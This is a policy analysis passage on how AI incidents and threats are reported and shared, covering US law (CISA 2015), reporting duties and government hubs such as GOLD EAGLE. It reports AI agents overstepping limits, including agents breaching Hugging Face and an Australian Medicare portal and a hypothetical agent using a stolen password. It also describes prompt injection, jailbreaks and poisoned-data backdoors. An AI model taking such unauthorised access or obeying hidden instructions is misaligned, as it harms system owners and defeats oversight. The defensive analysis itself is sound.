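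The immunity is harder to copy. NASA can offer it only because the FAA agreed, and no AI scheme has a comparable agreement with a regulator. A pilot can also write to NASA without asking an employer, whereas the Forum's agreement binds companies and SAFE's duties would fall on organisations. An engineer whose managers would rather not report a near miss has no obvious way to report it through either scheme. MITRE's form is open to anyone, but an employee who used it might still break a confidentiality agreement.

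ASIAS analysts also know how many flights took place, so they can calculate how often something goes wrong. AI companies don't yet pool equivalent numbers. Without them, twenty reports about one company's agents could mean that the agents are dangerous, or just that the company runs a great many of them and monitors them closely. SAFE could calculate rates fairly easily if members also reported how many agent sessions they ran. Members would find it harder to agree on what counts as a session, because one agent might answer a question in a second and another might work for a week.

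An aviation-style reporting system would miss much of AI. Every airliner has a known operator whose licence can be revoked, but anyone can download an AI agent and run it at home. Matias and Zhang report that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading program. No frontier developer would see such a program running, so the Forum's members could not report it. A victim could still report it through MITRE's open form.

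On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company. The pilot would partly meet Accascina's call for international participation, though companies might find it harder to trust many governments than a single space agency.

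### When removing the name isn't enough

A pilot's report is hard to trace because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six member companies. If one of them sent the others an unsigned report, each recipient could rule itself out and would have five possible senders left.

Privacy researchers measure this protection with *k-anonymity*. A report is k-anonymous if the details that a reader can check fit at least *k* possible sources. When a Forum member reads a fellow member's report, *k* is at most five, and every useful detail lowers it. If each detail, such as the date or the type of agent, rules out half of the remaining sources, it takes about log₂(*n*) details to narrow *n* possible sources to one. That is between two and three details for five possible sources and about ten for a thousand hospitals.

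News coverage makes the source even easier to identify. After July 16, an unsigned report about test agents that had broken into a company hosting AI models could only have referred to the Hugging Face breach. SAFE's serious incidents will often be public within 30 days, so anonymity would matter most for near misses. Companies also have the least reason to report these, since nobody outside would otherwise know about them.

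A host could make reports vaguer, but members need the details, as participants in the US programme AIS found. The host could also wait until several developers have reported the same weakness, then publish one combined warning. This would hide each source fairly well, but it would leave everyone else exposed in the meantime, which makes it a poor choice for urgent flaws.

For frontier developers, the Forum's approach therefore seems more realistic than anonymity. Members will know or guess who sent a report, so the Forum restricts what they can do with it. Anonymity is still worthwhile for banks, hospitals and other customers, because there are so many of them, but it protects only the customer. If a hospital anonymously reports that a named assistant leaked its records, readers will still know which developer to blame. The developer may not belong to the scheme, so a fair host would give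 it a chance to respond before passing the report on.

### Labels for passing information on

Even a report without names may be unsafe to share freely, for instance if it explains how to carry out an attack that still works. Security teams therefore use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022.

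| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely than it allows has to ask the source. One event can produce several documents with different labels. For example, the hospital might mark its full account TLP:RED, so that only the two MITRE analysts handling the case could read it. An anonymised version could go to the trusted contributors as TLP:AMBER, which would let a security firm in the group warn its clients. Once the developer of the hospital's assistant had fixed the weakness, MITRE could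 issue advice to everyone as TLP:CLEAR.

The labels are a convention. A company that ignores one may lose the trust of its peers and stop receiving reports, but it doesn't commit an offence by breaking the protocol itself. The labels also restrict only who sees the information, not how recipients use it. A rival that received a TLP:RED report could use it to improve its own product without breaking the label, as long as it didn't show the report to anyone. The Forum's list of permitted uses addresses this, so a scheme for competing developers would do well to have both labels and such a list. Neither would stop a court from ordering a company to hand over a report.

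## Legal protection, reporting duties and their gaps

Companies can face lawsuits for sharing a report or discussing it with competitors. In the United States, the main law that reduces these risks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which is separate from the agency also called CISA. The Act protects companies that share threat information but does not require them to share it. Other laws require companies to report AI incidents to governments, which may never tell other companies.

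### What the Act protects

The Act covers two kinds of information. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify things like a vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A *defensive measure* is anything applied to a computer system that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. If a hospital's AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email, the hidden text is an indicator and a filter that catches it is a defensive measure. Measures that damage or break into someone else's computers don't count, so a company can't use the Act to justify hacking its attacker in return.

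The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share this information with each other or with the federal government for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. A recipient must follow any lawful restrictions the sender sets. A Traffic Light Protocol label on an indicator may therefore have more legal force than the protocol alone gives it.

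| Risk to the company | What the Act does | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over sharing or receiving the information | People can still sue over the breach itself |
| Antitrust law | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other with threats | Price-fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal |
| Public-records requests | Governments must withhold what companies share | The same facts may be available elsewhere |
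| Loss of legal privilege or trade secrets | Giving information to the federal government waives neither | The Act has no matching rule for giving it to another company |
| Regulation | Governments may not use the information to regulate lawful activity | They may use it to help write cybersecurity rules |

Protection from lawsuits also depends on how a company sends the information. To be sure of it, a company that contacts the federal government electronically generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, according to the U.S. Code. There are exceptions for following up on an earlier report and for telling the company's own regulator about a threat. A developer that emails a contact at another agency about a new attack may lose the protection.

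The rule on legal privilege has a larger gap for AI exchanges. If a developer's lawyers write a confidential analysis of a breach, the developer can give indicators from it to the federal government and keep the right to withhold the analysis from someone who sues. It has no such assurance if it gives the same indicators to a rival or to an exchange such as SAFE. A cautious developer would probably write a separate factual account for the exchange and keep the lawyers' analysis to itself.

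The Act also limits what the government can do about free-riding. A private exchange can refuse companies that don't contribute. But according to the U.S. Code, the Act doesn't allow a federal agency to demand information, or to make its own sharing or the award of contracts conditional on receiving it. The federal programme AIS therefore has to persuade companies to contribute.

### Three AI cases

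The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Whether it covers an AI threat depends on definitions that Congress wrote for ordinary computer networks.

The Act may or may not cover a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. It defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Hidden text that makes an AI office assistant send out customer files clearly defeats such a control. It is less clear that a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus does so, because no data leaks, no system stops working, and the safeguard protects people outside the computer. The user may also have broken only the chatbot's terms of service, and the Act does not count a violation of consumer terms alone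 as a cybersecurity threat.

This uncertainty affects the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange jailbreaks. Their agreement includes legal protections, but it binds only the companies that signed it, so it can't stop an outsider from suing them or an antitrust authority from investigating.

*Distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, pose a similar problem. The copier may be an ordinary paying customer who has broken only the terms of service. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exchanging ways to detect copying, as Bloomberg reportedly found,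 they may have done so without the Act's protection.

A poisoned dataset fits the definition of a threat more easily, because an attacker who plants a backdoor in training data is trying to corrupt the system that someone will build from it. A developer could share the dataset's name, the pattern that triggers the backdoor and a few of the poisoned examples. It probably couldn't rely on the Act to share the whole dataset, since most of it wouldn't be needed to identify the threat and some might be personal information. The Act is harder to apply to a dataset that makes a model unreliable by accident. Nobody has attempted anything unauthorised, so a developer that warned others would have to argue that the flaw is a vulnerability an attacker could use.

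An agent that misbehaves can fit the definitions even when no attacker is involved. A threat has to involve an "unauthorized effort" that could harm a system or its data, but the definition doesn't mention human attackers or bad intent. Suppose an agent used an employee's password to enter a forbidden database. The agent's operator could share how it got in, because the exposed password is a vulnerability. The operator could also share what the agent took, because that is harm from an incident.

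The operator's legal protection would be less certain if it shared the agent's instructions and a full record of its actions. The Act covers these only if they are necessary to describe the threat, and a court might decide that the password alone was enough. Yet SAFE would tell its members to preserve these same records. If the agent instead deleted files that it had permission to delete, the Act probably wouldn't apply, even if the mistake was expensive.

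The doubts seem to discourage sharing. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites experts' concern that uncertainty over liability is a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The auditors add that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. Congress could fix much of this by extending the Act's definitions to cover safeguards against serious physical harm and agents that exceed their instructions.

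### Two lapses and a deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| To January 30, 2026 | Extended by the bill that ended the shutdown |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| To September 30, 2026 | Extended by a spending law |
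| To December 11, 2026 | Extended by a stopgap law approved on September 2 |

The February extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared information during the lapses were therefore protected, but they couldn't have known that when they shared it. During the first lapse, a former senior official of the agency CISA said in MeriTalk's *Shutdown Leaves Cyber Info Sharing in Legal Limbo Experts Warn* that information shared before September 30 kept its protection, but that anyone with news of a fresh attack would have to consult their company's lawyers before sharing it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that the government planned to keep AIS running throughout, so companies could still share information, but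 with less assurance of legal protection.

There is little evidence that the lapses did much harm. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act, companies might share less and the market for security services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. The lapses were probably too short to test the warning, because companies had good reason to expect that Congress would restore the law. But Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. If so, this is a bigger problem for AI than for banking, because most AI exchanges are new or still being planned, while companies in banking have exchanged threat information for years.

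### Why Congress hasn't renewed it

Most of those involved want a long renewal of CISA 2015. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress to extend the law for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that defenders need to share warnings faster because AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly, and that this speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". Senior cybersecurity officials in the Trump administration have also pressed for a straightforward extension.

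The main obstacle to a long-term renewal of the Act is Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would prevent the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". He is mainly angry at the agency CISA, which tried under President Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed free speech and said the work had already ended. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act.

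Peters has the better argument about the Act itself. The Act's definition of a threat already excludes anything protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. A false post about an election isn't a cyber threat indicator, and the Act gives nobody power to remove it. Paul could reply that his amendment deserves a vote and that attaching it to a law others badly want is the best way to advance it. That would explain his tactics, but it wouldn't identify any harm the Act has done to free speech.

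The House of Representatives passed a defence bill on July 22 that would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version leaves the extension out. On December 8, three days before the deadline, House lawmakers released a bill that would fund the government until March 19 and extend the Act for a much shorter period, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Congress had not yet passed it. Democrats take control of the Senate in the new year, and Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to replace Paul as the committee's chair.

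Even a ten-year renewal could disappoint AI developers. The business groups' argument is about AI being used to attack ordinary software, and the Act already covers software flaws. Extending the Act without amending it would leave the doubts about jailbreaks and distillation unresolved and remove the deadline that might force Congress to address them. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that gives legislators time to update the definitions. This seems better, provided the renewal lasts long enough for new exchanges to plan around it.

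### Duties to report

The Act creates no duty to share information or to warn a company in danger. A separate US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. But the agency CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules, and the White House has been reviewing them since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. When reporting starts, the U.S. Code will require courts to dismiss lawsuits over the submission of a report and will exempt the reports from public-records laws.

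The European Union's AI Act has two sets of duties. Article 55 has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

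California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to frontier developers since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Serious cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for payments | The agency CISA |
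| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | The national market regulator |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

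California sets a high threshold for reporting. Most of its categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The models that broke into Hugging Face reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Unless they also deceived OpenAI in that way, California probably didn't require a report.

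Other companies see little of what is reported under these laws. The Congressional Research Service points out that CIRCIA reports go only from companies to the government. In Europe, authorities have to protect the trade secrets in the reports they receive. A business that uses a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about a serious incident, but doesn't have to tell the provider's rivals. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, so a developer that relied on them could wait many months to learn of a weakness in its own models.

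Reporting to regulators and sharing with other developers serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. Regulators need reports to find out which companies are careless, while rival developers need the technical details quickly and don't need to know who was to blame. Regulators could serve both purposes if they passed an anonymised technical warning to an exchange within days of receiving a report.

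### What Australia wasn't told

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay would have mattered more if the effects had been serious. Until officials knew about the breach, they had no particular reason to search the portal's records, fix the weakness or warn patients. Someone else could have exploited it in the meantime. Data breach laws didn't solve the problem, because they usually require the organisation that holds the records to report a breach, and it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

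None of the US arrangements would have filled this gap. CISA 2015 protects a company that warns a victim but does not require the warning. California's law would probably not have applied to a breach with minor effects, and it requires a report to the state, not to the victim. The Frontier Model Forum shares information among its members, which do not include the Australian government.

OpenAI was much quicker in the Hugging Face case, where it disclosed its role five days after the victim announced the attack. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have discovered them in different ways, but the contrast illustrates a weakness of voluntary notification. A developer has a strong reason to explain itself once a victim has gone public, but it can stay silent with few immediate consequences if the victim hasn't noticed the attack, which is when the victim most needs to be told.

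SAFE's draft includes the right remedy, a duty to notify the affected organisation as soon as possible, but only for companies that join. A law could extend it to every developer whose agent enters someone else's system, whatever the damage. That might still not be enough, because deadlines usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't check what its agents have done may never have to meet one. The law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

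### Whether a report can be used against its author

A company that reports a breach or a flaw may fear that the government will use the report against it. CISA 2015 partly addresses this fear. When a company shares an indicator with the federal government, federal, state and local authorities may not use it to regulate lawful activity, including through enforcement action. If a developer reports a vulnerability in its model through the proper channel, an agency shouldn't be able to use that report to penalise the lawful sale of the model.

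But the ban protects only lawful activity, and breaking into someone else's computer can be a crime. The Act expressly lets federal agencies use shared information to investigate and prosecute several offences, including those in the main US law against computer hacking. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a developer intended its agent to break in, but the developer's lawyers will still notice that the report could become evidence.

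The ban also applies only to the shared information, not to the facts behind it. If an agency learns of the same flaw from a newspaper, its own tests or a mandatory report, the Act doesn't stop it from acting. The company might then suspect that its confidential report had prompted the investigation, but would find that hard to prove. The Act doesn't bind foreign governments, so it would not have protected OpenAI from Australian regulators if the company had told them about the Medicare breach in June.

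US officials appear to accept that fear of legal consequences keeps companies from reporting attacks. On November 12, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without that fear, according to EconoTimes, but it adopted no new protection. A waiver of penalties, like the one pilots get, could work for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss. It would be harder to justify for a developer whose agent had taken patients' records, unless the developer had to tell the victim first to qualify.

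## Government hubs for AI threat information

Legal protection makes companies more willing to report threats, but someone also has to receive the reports and act on them. In July 2026 the US government opened a hub called GOLD EAGLE, which collects reports of flaws that AI has found in ordinary software. Two other hubs have only been proposed. An AI-ISAC would circulate warnings about threats to AI systems, and an "AI threat fusion centre" would let frontier developers and intelligence agencies exchange secret information about misuse.

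### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline, and said it was already receiving reports.

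The clearinghouse is a small part of the order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) lists the other provisions. Agencies must widen access to AI-based defensive tools, develop a way to measure how good new models are at hacking, and offer developers a voluntary framework for working with the government. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order rules out compulsory licensing of AI, and joining GOLD EAGLE is voluntary. Officials can tell a software maker that a flaw is urgent, but they can't use the clearinghouse to force the company to patch it.

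It has been less clear who is in charge. The Treasury manages GOLD EAGLE with contributions from CISA and the defence department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But a day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations. In August CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. The arrangement could change again, because the White House was reorganising its cyber staff in November after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

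Choosing the Treasury made some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that this work depends on trust, and that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for it. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had already given the job to CISA, and argued for restaffing that agency instead. Their criticism is fair, though the Treasury relies on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help with the technical work. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

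The White House credited open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies with helping build the system, but didn't name any. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and officials told reporters they would use Mythos to look for flaws. A month earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline because of security worries.

### How a flaw passes through GOLD EAGLE

Suppose a bank uses an open-source program to unpack compressed files. The bank has an AI model check the code, and the model finds a mistake that would let an intruder take over any computer that opens a specially made file. Hundreds of hospitals and utilities use the same program, and several are running similar checks.

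GOLD EAGLE should reduce this duplication by coordinating who scans what. Moussouris doubts it will achieve much, because researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from repeating one another's scans.

The bank then reports what it found, but accounts differ on where the report goes first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House had chosen the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw in private. K&L Gates describes GOLD EAGLE as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and forwards selected ones to VINCE. CISA's August fact sheet fits the second account better. According to ExecutiveGov, a report becomes a case in VINCE if it meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, in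 which the software's maker hears about a flaw before the public does.

*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that people who find flaws without AI should still report them directly to VINCE. CERT/CC has run VINCE since 2020, although CyberScoop described it as new. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how much a reporter can take part in discussing the case.

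Next, GOLD EAGLE merges duplicate reports, so that thirty reports of the bank's flaw become one case, and checks that the flaw is real. AI models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which waste the time of the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from nonsense. If he is right, merging duplicates is now more useful than checking for false reports.

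CERT/CC and CISA already share a method for ranking flaws, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a series of questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how badly an attack would affect essential services. The answers lead to a decision rather than a numerical score, ranging from watching the flaw to acting on it immediately. The bank's flaw would rank high if hospitals depended on the program, even if nobody had exploited the flaw yet. Officials can also use intelligence about what foreign hackers are looking for, which a software maker usually doesn't have.

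A team of engineers from industry and government then works on the most urgent flaws, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This could help most when a program's only maintainer is a volunteer with no time to write a patch. Somebody also has to tell users about the patch. Some can't install it, for example because their industrial equipment runs on custom-built software, so they need advice on other ways to reduce the risk.

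Timing the warning is difficult. A hospital would like to know about the flaw before a patch exists so it can block suspicious files, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute details safely.

### What GOLD EAGLE has achieved

The government has given little evidence of GOLD EAGLE's results. Its launch statement didn't include the number of flaws the programme had received, confirmed or repaired, and a month later Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. At the end of July, K&L Gates reported that officials hadn't published how companies could join, how they would protect submissions, or how they would set priorities. CISA's August guidance explained where to send reports but left many of those questions unanswered. Moussouris advised officials to record a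 baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful figures would be the time from report to patch and the share of reports that gave the software's maker new information.

Speed matters because attackers can now use AI to write a working attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March the security firm Mandiant said that attacks on a flaw came an average of seven days before the patch. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, and that reports could wait weeks or months.

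A backlog would also make GOLD EAGLE a greater security risk, because a spy who broke into its database could steal all the unexamined flaws at once, which would be far easier than finding them one by one. The number of reports waiting is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average wait in days. At 100 reports a day, a three-day wait would leave about 300 unexamined flaws in the database, and a month's wait would leave about 3,000. More analysts would shorten the wait and so reduce the number of flaws a spy could steal.

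Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The Treasury's role as host adds to this concern because the department contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. K&L Gates adds that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government, so a company shouldn't assume that CISA 2015 protects it. Researchers who report flaws have even less legal protection. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but any administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

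Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Flaws that have no fix yet most need coordination, but Barney thinks companies will be especially reluctant to tell the government about them. He wants Congress to protect companies that try to do the right thing.

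GOLD EAGLE has private competitors too. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have launched Lightwell, Chainguard has launched Athena, and the Linux Foundation has Akrites. Stamos thinks the private sector is doing the job well enough without the government. Lorenc expects most people to report a flaw to the software's maker first, and to use GOLD EAGLE when they know the flaw needs national coordination. This seems the best role for it, because a company can fix a flaw in its own phone game without federal help but can't, on its own, warn every hospital and power station that uses a shared piece of software.

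GOLD EAGLE isn't designed for attacks on AI systems. Its analysts could handle a coding flaw in software that runs AI, such as the weakness in Ray that led to the ShadowRay attacks, but they would treat it like a flaw in any other program. Companies should report active security incidents through existing channels, not GOLD EAGLE.

### The AI-ISAC and an earlier playbook

CISA had already tried to organise the sharing of information about attacks on AI. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that began in 2021, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The partnership had run two exercises in 2024, one of which simulated an attack on AI in financial services, with about 150 participants. The playbook set out which details of an attack or weakness companies should voluntarily report to CISA, and how CISA would analyse them and pass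 them on.

The playbook was a procedure for an existing agency, CISA, so it depended on CISA's staff and contacts. The Trump administration then weakened both. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration "hollowed out" CISA, ended an important mechanism for collaboration and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

In July 2025 the same administration proposed an AI-ISAC in *America's AI Action Plan*. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the National Cyber Director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The AI-ISAC would share information about threats to AI across the critical infrastructure sectors, so its likely members would be banks, hospitals, energy companies and other users of AI. A government-led ISAC would be unusual, since companies run many of the existing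 ones.

The AI-ISAC doesn't appear to have opened. Wiley's September 2026 list of new options for sharing AI-related vulnerabilities included a Californian programme, several private schemes and GOLD EAGLE, but no AI-ISAC. This is weak evidence, because the list was about software flaws. But the administration had a working clearinghouse six weeks after ordering one, while its plan for an AI-ISAC was already a year old. Officials seem to have given software flaws priority over attacks on AI.

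AI has no critical infrastructure sector of its own in the United States. Frontier developers such as Google and Microsoft belong to the information technology sector, but an AI-ISAC designed mainly for companies that use AI could still leave developers out. That would be a mistake, because a bank can see that its assistant obeyed a hidden instruction, but only the developer can retrain the model or check whether the same wording has reached thousands of other customers. Recent proposals also support including developers. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends secure channels through which the government could learn how companies protect their most advanced internal models. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that US security agencies can already share intelligence about cyber threats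 with AI companies.

There is a reasonable case for keeping developers at a distance, because a bank may speak less freely in front of a supplier it is thinking of replacing or suing. An AI-ISAC could solve this by giving developers the technical details of an attack without the customer's name, and requiring them to report whether they had seen it elsewhere.

The federal AI task force has concentrated on users of AI, and its November discussion was about easing their legal fears. With legal protection alone, they still wouldn't know where to report. A bank whose chatbot is attacked can currently go to its regulator, CISA, the FBI or the banks' own ISAC, or use MITRE's form. If five banks suffered the same attack and each reported it to a different place, nobody might notice the connection. The task force could reduce this risk by asking the recipients to pass anonymised details to a single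 body, which could be an AI-ISAC.

### A centre for secret intelligence

An ISAC mostly shares information that its members can read without a security clearance. This is a serious limit when a foreign state wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon. The model's developer can see suspicious questions but may not know who is asking them, and an intelligence agency may know that a foreign laboratory is working on a weapon without knowing that its staff are using an American chatbot.

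*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre to combine these two kinds of knowledge. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She would start with biology, because experts largely agree that the risk is coming and companies have no established channel for discussing it with the government. People know how to report attacks on computers because they are common, but biological misuse is rare and much of what governments know about it is secret.

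Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors had targeted them. They would not send trade secrets or logs that identify users. Intelligence staff would compare this material with their own, produce joint assessments and run secret tests of frontier models.

An agency might learn from an informant that a foreign laboratory is trying to solve a particular technical problem. Telling a developer everything might expose the informant. Hersman suggests "tear line" reports, which contain a less secret version of the information that agencies can share more widely. The agency could tell the developer which combination of questions to look for without saying how it knew. The developer could then search its records, block the accounts involved and tell the agency what their users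 had asked.

Staffing would be difficult because only US citizens could get clearances, many people at frontier companies come from other countries, and the clearance process is slow. An engineer might learn about a threat at the centre and be unable to explain it to the colleague who had to change the model. Hersman therefore proposes a small core of cleared experts and one-time briefings for others when necessary. Tear-line reports would probably matter more to most engineers than the secret versions.

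The legal obstacles differ from those facing GOLD EAGLE. Some findings about biology fall under export controls, so a company that sends them to the wrong person could face civil or criminal penalties, and it is safer to share nothing. Hersman wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and a firewall to stop regulators or police from using their information to punish them. She also says the centre should not itself collect foreign intelligence or enforce domestic law. Companies would need to trust these promises, and she admits that trust was low after the government forced Anthropic's models offline in June. A firewall set by statute would reassure them more than one set by presidential order, because the next president could cancel the order.

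IAPS recommends using existing bodies instead of creating a new centre. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, would collect secret threat information, while CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. This would be quicker to set up, but it wouldn't by itself bring company experts and intelligence analysts together to work in one place, which is the main attraction of Hersman's plan.

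| | GOLD EAGLE | AI-ISAC | AI threat fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Running since July 2026 | Proposed in July 2025 | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Inputs | Flaws that AI has found in software | Information about threats to AI systems | Signs of dangerous misuse, test results and secret intelligence |
| Members | Agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source groups and AI developers | Critical infrastructure companies, and perhaps frontier developers | Frontier developers, CAISI and intelligence agencies |
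| Access to secret intelligence | The National Security Agency advised on its creation; no announced access for companies | Not spelled out in the plan | Yes, for cleared staff |
| Output | Confirmed and ranked flaws, patches and advice | Warnings for infrastructure companies | Secret assessments, with less sensitive versions for wider use |

A hospital would get patches from GOLD EAGLE and warnings about its chatbot from an AI-ISAC, but would probably never deal with the fusion centre. The fusion centre might be the most valuable of the three for a frontier developer, because it would provide information the company can't buy or discover itself.

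### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

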